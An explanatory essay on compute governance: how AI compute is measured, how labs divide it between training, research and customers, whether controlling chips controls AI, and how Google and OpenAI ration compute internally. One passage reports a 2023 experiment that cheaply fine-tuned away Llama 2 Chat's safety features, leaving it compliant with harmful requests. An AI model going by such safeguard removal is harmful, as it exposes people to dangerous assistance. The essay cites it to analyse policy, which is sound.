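# Control of computing power as AI governance: who allocates it, and whether that controls deployed systems

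## What is compute, and what do AI companies spend it on?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. It is one of the three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms, and it is the hardest to share. Anyone can copy a dataset or code, but compute comes from physical chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the time a chip spends on one job is unavailable for any other. Whoever holds the chips has to decide what to use them for, and most leading AI companies say they cannot buy as many as they want.

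Compute governance means using control over compute to shape who builds or runs AI, and how. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists allocation among the powers that compute offers policymakers, meaning influence over which AI systems are built, when they are built, and who has them. The paper uses "policymakers" to include decision-makers at AI companies as well as governments.

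### Chips, and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that performs the huge numbers of parallel multiplications and additions neural networks need. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on the industry. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, with the power supply, cooling and networking that let them work as one machine. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so outsiders often estimate the number from power capacity, measured in gigawatts (billions of watts). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to do this for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

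The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real jobs run below that peak because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another, and for engineers to restart crashed runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that two Chinese developers got between 15% and 35% of peak speed from similar chips in the main stage of training. At 30%, an H100 does about 10^18 useful operations in an hour.

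Fleets mix chips of many makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the world's capacity for running agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

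### Training, experiments and inference

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the largest single run, the developer passes trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning typically follows. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems or coding, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation in this stage goes to generating the attempts, which is the same computation as inference, the running of a model to produce output. Researchers also run experiments, many of them small, to decide which ideas to try in a large run.

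Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward step takes about twice as much compute as the first, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Both formulas leave out some extra computation for very long texts. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the parameters in use count.

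Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. H100s running at 30% of peak would need about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks with 10,000 chips. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $8 million and $17 million. This is a modest run by current standards. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times as much.

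Running the finished model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it must generate about 30 trillion tokens before inference has used as much compute as training did. That is three tokens of output for every token of training data, and the ratio is the same for a model of any size because the number of parameters cancels when one formula is divided by the other. Spending on inference catches up with spending on training sooner than this, because chips usually run further below their peak in inference than in training. Reading a token in a prompt also takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. A customer using 800,000 output tokens a minute, the limit Anthropic set in 2026 for one of its upper tiers of business users, would need 71 years to reach 30 trillion, while a thousand such customers would need 26 days.

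### How a company's compute divides

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's filing that year to sell shares to the public. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, or 27% at most. The outlet estimates that free use of Claude took up to $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The share for paying customers had been as high as 44% a year earlier. It fell even though revenue rose fourteenfold. Some of the fall may be due to a shortage of compute, since Anthropic said customers wanted more than it had.

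OpenAI seems to have divided its compute differently, at least in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split that year at roughly half for research and development and half for inference. Research had taken the larger share the year before.

Neither company's figures isolate the final training run, which produces a named model. Denain and Wu estimated its share of research and development compute spending at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong, it was 12.3% and 22.6% respectively. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's ratio still held in 2025, final runs took about a twentieth of all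 its compute.

These shares are highly uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the pattern holds across companies whose budgets differ more than twentyfold. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer from others can avoid much of the expense. MiniMax's higher ratio is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is not, and three data points are too few to settle the question.

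The categories are getting harder to separate. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Running these agents is inference, but its purpose is research. The same hardware can also switch between uses within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic used part of Amazon's Project Rainier complex for training runs in the evening and paused them in the daytime, when customers' demand rose. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads." Some hardware is less flexible. Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, has a mixture of GPU types that made it awkward for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's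 inefficient mixed-architecture design*, and it now runs inference.

### How large the leading fleets are

The figures below are Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates of the compute each of five leading American developers used, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
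| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because both companies own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business and divides the rest between DeepMind and other internal work such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI compute at around 16 million H100-equivalents, and the five together probably used less than half of it.

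All of these numbers are much larger by now. Forecasts cited in the same analysis put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. With better chips, that means roughly four times the compute of a year before, or about 7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and nearly 5 million for Anthropic, based on the December 2025 medians. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. In the same quarter Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

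### One chip-hour and its allocators

Several companies helped determine who would use the GPUs in the Colossus 1 data center. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, allocated capacity to Nvidia on production lines that also serve Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia chose which buyers to supply, and these GPUs went to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX is an unusual owner, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Like any cloud company, SpaceX could use the GPUs for its own models, called Grok, or rent them out. In the spring of 2026, it rented all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, to its competitor Anthropic.

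Anthropic then had to choose whether to give the hour of computing time to its customers or its researchers, and it chose its customers. As part of the deal, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying subscribers of Claude Code, its programming agent, and raised the output limit for its lowest tier of business users from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens a minute (The Decoder, *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*). Had the hour gone to research, someone would have had to choose between teams that wanted it for a pretraining experiment, a reinforcement learning run or a safety test.

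The agent itself makes the last decisions about how compute is used. Within its user's limit, it determines whether to read four files or forty, run the tests again, or hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed can process about 5 million tokens in an hour. Inference usually runs at a lower share of peak speed, so the number would be smaller.

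Decisions near the top of this chain come years before those at the bottom. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying chips in bulk takes about half a year, constructing a large data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Anthropic can change a usage limit far faster, but only within the capacity it ordered 12 to 18 months before. Its suppliers also keep some control over that capacity. Once the initial terms run out in early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their arrangement on 90 days' notice. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that compute from its suppliers might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop rival models. Sometimes a developer does not control the chips that run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's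 models for its own cloud customers on chips that are separate from OpenAI's fleet and may equal a quarter of its size.

Each of these decisions is recorded somewhere, such as in a purchase order, a cloud contract, a team's quota on the cluster, or a customer's limit in tokens per minute. The compute ledger is the record of how much compute each team, customer or system may use and how much it has used. Ledger control is the power to set its entries. The ledger can span several documents, and the amount used can differ from the amount allowed. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and must pay the difference if it uses less. Control at one level does not give control at the next. A cloud company can withdraw a block of chips without knowing whose experiment was running on them. Some entries are public, such as the token limits on Claude, but Anthropic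 does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

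## Why would control of compute amount to control of AI?

Whoever sets the entries in a compute ledger decides who gets chips. The claim that this person therefore governs AI is stronger. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) made an early version of that claim, when many attempts to govern AI were principles and voluntary standards. Hwang expected these to become harder to enforce as more people gained access to the technology, and suggested hardware as a further point of control. Compared with software and data, hardware has more centralised production, is easier to monitor, and gives people fewer ways around the rules. Hwang also warned that this advantage might not last, because researchers could find training methods that need less computation, and dependence on chips would give them a reason to look.

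Six years later Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, built a full case on two claims, that compute largely determines how capable the most advanced models are and that governments and companies can control it in practice.

One argument for the importance of compute is that developers use far more of it than they used to. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in about 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Cheaper chips explain little of this growth. The number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, which gives a factor of about 40 to 90 over the same period. Developers got the remaining factor of several million by spending more, and they kept spending because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found that a language model's loss (its error in predicting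 the next token) falls as a power law in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about the same percentage. These scaling laws are much less reliable for predicting whether a model can do a particular task.

### Four properties of compute

The argument that compute can be controlled starts with the size of AI installations, which makes them detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A building that uses this much power needs permits and a grid connection. A determined owner might still hide a cluster underground, and finding a building does not reveal which models run inside it.

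Compute is also excludable, because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody has that kind of control over an algorithm once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, and protesters against later controls wore its source code on T-shirts.

Chips are easy to quantify, since anyone with access can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable unit for researchers' talent. The supply chain is also very concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, depends on those machines, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google's chips have since become a serious alternative to Nvidia's,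 but TSMC makes those as well.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs to AI, and against the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
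| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, not based on measurements. Judging by the ratings for trained models, systems in use may be hard to control. Few companies can produce a frontier model, but the model is a file, and once it leaks or its developer deliberately releases it, the developer can no longer stop anyone from running it.

### What a policymaker could do with them

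Sastry and colleagues think these properties give policymakers three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can estimate what it could train, and reports from cloud companies would show who rents chips. Some proposals go further, such as an international registry that would track every chip transfer.

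Allocation includes subsidies for public-interest research, chips for poorer countries, and a joint international laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN. It can also be used to influence the pace of the whole field. A government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers produce each year, but prices would rise, and the government still wouldn't control who got the chips. A more elaborate option is a compute reserve, somewhat like a strategic oil reserve. One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them at a rate they considered safe. If AI seemed to be moving a little too fast, the reserve might fill half of each order and hold the other half for at least six months, renting those chips out for graphics rendering in the meantime. This would be expensive, because chips lose value while they are held back. It would also give a few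 officials power over an entire technology, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

Enforcement means preventing violations of the rules or responding to them. A cloud company could demand an audit before a large deployment, or cut off a customer who broke the terms. Other proposals build the rule into the chip. A chip might communicate at full speed only with a pre-approved set of other chips, which would stop anyone from linking thousands of them for a big training run, or it might slow down when its digital licence expired. It might also be built not to start a large job until several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues describe such mechanisms as highly speculative, and hackers could attack a remote off-switch.

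### The comparison with uranium

Chip factories and data centres turn raw materials into trained AI models, much as mining and enrichment turn ore into nuclear fuel or bomb material. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades with records, serial numbers, site visits and export controls. Chips might be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

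The comparison with uranium is imperfect in several ways, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes a raw material, data. Chips also emit no radiation that a detector at a port could pick up. The biggest difference is that someone who steals a trained model's parameters has the finished product and doesn't need the compute used to train it. A thief with the design of a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, and past attempts at proliferation suggest that the design alone is often not enough.

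In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, because the core techniques are well known and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. That seems at odds with the fact that the industry's richest companies cannot buy enough chips. I think the disagreement is mostly about which goal a restriction serves.

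Chips are a bottleneck for anyone who wants to build the best AI model in the world, but only a minor one for anyone willing to run a copy of a model that is a few months older.

### Stopping, slowing and steering

Stripped of detail, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can train a frontier model without a very large amount of compute.
2. That compute comes from physical chips, which their holder can count and can refuse to others.
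3. So few companies make or own enough of these chips that a developer who meets a refusal has nowhere else to go.
4. More compute makes models more capable, and the other inputs cannot make up for a shortage.
5. Therefore, whoever controls the chips controls AI.

The word "controls" is ambiguous. It could mean that whoever holds the compute can stop a project, slow the field, or steer what AI systems do.

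The premises best support the claim that whoever controls compute can stop an AI project. If a training run needs 10,000 chips for three weeks and the owner withdraws them after one week, the run ends, regardless of its purpose or how good its engineers are. This applies only to projects that need a lot of compute and have not yet finished. It also fails if the developer can go to another supplier, so the premise to check in any real case is that alternatives are scarce.

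Slowing the whole field is harder, because whoever controls compute must restrict many developers at once, for years, and they must have no other way to make up for the lost compute. Algorithms keep getting more efficient even when the chip supply doesn't grow, so limiting chips slows progress less than it slows the growth of compute. Some slowing still seems likely, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

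The argument that controlling compute lets someone steer AI systems lacks the premise that the amount of compute a system receives determines how it behaves. Compute can be necessary for a system's behaviour without determining it. Two companies could each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train models of the same size, one to refuse help with weapons and the other to give it, and their compute records would be identical. Very little compute can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent $200, using a single GPU, to train away the safety features of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model then complied with the vast majority of requests for harmful information.

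An allocator can steer AI in a looser sense by choosing which projects get chips, such as medical research, and so influencing what systems exist. But the allocator needs to know in advance which projects will do good, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and controlling the chips does not provide that knowledge.

### Development and deployment

Most industries face rules on their products, so rules on AI's inputs need a justification. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for frontier AI to include regulation of deployment (the use of finished models), but they argue that this cannot prevent the worst harms alone, because regulators will miss some deployments. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and people can share or steal the parameters. Limited use can also cause great harm. A model could design a new pathogen for a single user, and a company could cause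 an accident with a model that it runs only internally.

This is a good reason to watch development, but it also weakens the case for governing deployed systems through compute, because a regulator cannot ration the computers that run a small copy if it cannot find them. Controlling compute gives regulators more influence over large services, which need thousands of chips to answer their users. Even there, Sastry and colleagues caution that some uses of a model matter far more than others, so the amount of compute is a rough guide to its effects.

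### The power of the purse

Political writers made the same argument about money long before anyone made it about chips. *The Federalist 58* (1788), an essay usually attributed to James Madison, defended the proposed US constitution against critics who feared that small states might use their weight in the Senate to stop the House of Representatives from gaining seats as the population grew. Madison replied that the House alone can propose the money that government runs on, and can refuse it until the Senate gives way. He called this power "the most compleat and effectual weapon with which any constitution can arm" the people's representatives, and credited it with the long rise of the British House of Commons.

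Madison also raised the objection that a House which withholds money from the government harms itself. He answered that the Senate or the president would yield first, because people in power personally lose more from a breakdown when they are fewer and their positions are more permanent and conspicuous. A cloud company faces a similar problem when it threatens to cut off a large tenant. It loses the rent if it carries out the threat, and the tenant will give in only if losing the chips would hurt more.

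*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) gives a more general account from organisation theory. It explains what organisations do partly by their dependence on others for resources, and American defence contractors are one of its two case studies. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the sources of dependence include how important the resource is, how concentrated control over it is, and how much discretion someone has over its allocation. The first two have close counterparts in the argument about compute, but discretion does not and is easy to overlook. For example, an owner that has promised its chips to a customer for five years still has the chips but has little discretion over who uses them.

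A well-known weakness of budget control is that agencies and managers spend money in ways the budget-holder did not intend. They know more about the work than the people who pay for it, and sometimes they find another source of funds. After Congress barred US intelligence agencies in 1984 from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff raised money from foreign governments and diverted proceeds from secret arms sales to Iran.

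Whoever allocates compute can't easily verify what it is used for. A team that receives 1,000 chips for safety tests can run something else on them, and the chips process only low-level instructions, which carry no label for their purpose. A data centre operator knows how many chip-hours a customer has bought, which can rule out a frontier training run, and network traffic helps to distinguish training from inference, but neither shows what the customer wants the model for.

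### Risks, guardrails and the case for resilience

More detailed monitoring would help, but it has risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on cloud use could expose private information and trade secrets, and that a central store of them would attract spies. They also worry that companies could capture a regulator that decides who gets compute, and that a government could use the same authority to entrench itself.

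Their guardrails would limit the controls to large AI installations. Data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so the rules need not affect ordinary computers. They also want technology that reveals as little as possible, perhaps only a yes-or-no answer on whether a computation followed the rules. They would keep compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, review the controls at least once a year, and add legal protections such as judicial review and safeguards for whistle-blowers.

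The exemption for small-scale computing leaves a gap, because some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. That is about 100,000 hours on one H100 at 30% of peak speed, or at most $300,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. AlphaFold is benign, but a harmful biological model that needed as little compute would escape controls that focus on giant clusters. Sastry and colleagues accept that such models need other policies. They suggest using the large amount of compute that can be governed to build defences before dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop.

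Narayanan and Kapoor would centre policy on defence. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) contrasts nonproliferation, which limits the number of actors with powerful AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. The resilience measures they favour work whether or not the attacker used AI. They include screening synthetic biology orders better and tracking dangerous materials more closely to counter bioweapons, and patching flaws faster and paying people who report them to counter cyberattacks.

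Critics of restricting access have two main objections. The first is that the restrictions have to keep growing. As capable models become cheaper to build, a government that starts by restricting chips will need to limit open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. The second is that this approach is brittle. If a country relies on a single chokepoint, a leaked model or a cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy. And when a market has few models, one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

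*AI as Normal Technology* treats the cost of training a leading model as insignificant for states and well-funded organisations, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion on compute in one quarter. Developers who follow the leaders can spend much less, though, and they are the main concern when the danger is misuse. Resilience depends on many agencies working together competently, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record at this. Their position is least persuasive to someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control. They regard that risk as speculative, and they accept that spreading powerful models widely could make it worse.

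The two sides disagree less about timing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability becomes widely available more than whether it does. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention. They agree that a delay can give defenders time to prepare, but they expect it to last only months.

### Three tests for the evidence

The argument holds in practice only to the extent that whoever holds the compute can withhold it. Owning chips is not enough if a contract obliges the owner to supply them, or if the owner needs the income more than the customer needs the chips. Credible evidence would be a case in which a holder refused to supply compute, or won a concession by threatening to refuse.

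The power that comes from controlling compute depends partly on whether the target can find a substitute. The target might buy older chips, rent from a foreign cloud, improve its algorithms, or start from an existing open-weight model. A substitute that costs twice as much and arrives two years late still leaves the holder with considerable power, so the useful evidence is about how much substitutes cost and how long they take to obtain.

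One test is whether a change in compute allocation changes what AI systems do. Allocation records alone can't show this, because a team's compute can fall by half while its model answers users exactly as before. Someone has to compare the system's behaviour before and after the change, and separate the effect of compute from that of any retraining or new rules that came with it.

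## Who divides up the compute inside an AI company?

Managers at AI companies routinely turn down requests for compute, and several researchers have described what they did when they could not get enough. Most of these researchers worked at Google or OpenAI and have since left, often to found their own companies. Saying they quit over a shortage of chips makes them look good, so their accounts need checking against the companies' statements and, where possible, against figures.

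### From a market to a plan at Google

Google Brain, one of the two labs that merged into today's Google DeepMind, used a kind of internal market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, at a price that moved with demand. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, described the system in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times. Goldie said colleagues pooled their credits and spent each other's while the owners were asleep or on holiday.

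With a market like this, managers don't have to judge every idea. When the chips are busy, the price rises and people who can wait do so. But the market handles very large jobs badly. If 500 researchers shared 10,000 H100s equally, each would have 20. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, so one researcher would need 32 years. All 500 together could do it in a little over three weeks, but only if they all stopped using their chips for anything else. Few people would volunteer to do that, so someone needs the authority to order it.

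The problem rarely came up while models were small. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google turned to large language models. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab with more top-down management, and Gemini, the company's flagship model, became the priority. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but less is available while a large model is being trained. In 2024, according to Dai, one training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

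Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Unnamed sources also told the Journal that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he took a chairman's role in August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If both accounts are right, even the head of DeepMind did not fully control how the lab's compute was allocated.

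Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers against long-term research.

### OpenAI's list of 300 projects

At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for compute credits, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, a 2025 Core Memory podcast interview, chief research officer Mark Chen said that every one to two months he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, for a research staff of about 500. Chen said that he uses the allocation partly to show staff what the priorities are, and that people get creative about "backroom deals" for GPUs.

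Half a year later, in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that OpenAI was trying to be more directive. Leaders now give large blocks of compute to a few big bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation, covering areas such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. Managers also receive a flexible pool, which they can spend on projects they believe in or use to adjust their leaders' allocations. Chen and Pachocki set the main allocations and deliberately let other people change some of them.

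The researchers who lose out under this system tend to work on something other than language models. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that such researchers often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. Chen disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of bottom-up projects.

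That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that research and development of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Chen may have meant the majority of research compute. He had told Core Memory that exploration uses more compute than training the finished models, which fits Epoch AI's finding that final training runs are a small share of research spending. But Chen and the people who complained could both be right if exploration took most of the research budget and nearly all of it went to language models.

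### Customers or researchers

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that the company's cloud business is always giving up some short-term revenue to leave compute for frontier AI, according to Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. Google's businesses make long-term plans based on expected demand and existing contracts, but DeepMind's needs come first. But some current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes lose out to paying customers. Both accounts can be true if most of DeepMind's compute goes to Gemini, because a researcher with a side project would then benefit little from DeepMind's priority. Pichai also said that Google's compute today depends on decisions he made in 2024.

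Microsoft seems to put its own products ahead of its cloud customers. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft executives told Business Insider the company was so short of compute that it served Copilot, its AI assistant, before customers of its Azure cloud. Quotas for Azure's sales staff were still going up by 30%. But Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said early in 2026 that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs the company was buying, for most of the chips' useful life (Computer Weekly, *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*). The priority for Copilot therefore probably applies mainly to the capacity those contracts leave over.

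According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. By Tom's Hardware's figures, about a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers and at least 70% to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, despite unmet demand from customers. Serving also became more efficient, so the rise in spending understates how much more work Claude did for customers.

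Anthropic can ease the conflict in two ways. It can buy extra compute at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit, and it can use Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips interchangeably, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript with a summary.

There is much less evidence about Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in 2025 that the company's new AI lab would have more compute per researcher than any other. In 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Meta debated whether to supply chips to Anthropic and decided against it for now. Neither shows how Meta divides compute among its researchers.

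### What the allocations changed

How compute is divided affects which questions researchers choose. Google researchers who want more compute often pick short-term problems whose solutions might go into the next version of Gemini, Dai said, because leaders find those easier to justify. Tom McGrath left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. He said some researchers at the top labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other topics, partly because they would otherwise get no chips.

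In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. After talking to colleagues about working on the problem, he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, so he left and founded a startup, Elorian, to build models that reason about images. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. He left in 2024 with a colleague, Misha Laskin, to found ReflectionAI.

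Goldie's case is more informative because Google tried to keep her by offering more compute. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million. She says it has about as much compute as Google had offered her, and that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me" for permission. Outside compute fully replaced Google's for Goldie, but someone whom investors would not back has far fewer options and is less likely to appear in a newspaper article about leaving. Going elsewhere is also getting more expensive. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by the Wall Street Journal.

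Noam Shazeer's reason for leaving Google is less clear. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his own startup. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Soon afterwards he left for OpenAI, where he leads research on model architecture. The timing suggests a connection, but in his public announcement, according to the Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*, he said he was looking forward to working with OpenAI's team. Google thanked him for his contributions.

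The link to compute is stronger for Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who left in January 2026. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Tworek said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. The newspaper reports that Andrea Vallone and Tom Cunningham also left over the change in strategy, but the disputes it describes in their cases were not about compute. Vallone reportedly had an "impossible" assignment to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT, and Cunningham suggested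 that the company's economic research was becoming less impartial.

Some projects ended while their researchers stayed. OpenAI wound down several projects unrelated to language models, one person told the Financial Times. It also decided not to develop Sora alongside its GPT models for the same applications. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the two are built in very different ways and pursuing both was very hard. Research on Sora continues, now with robotics in mind.

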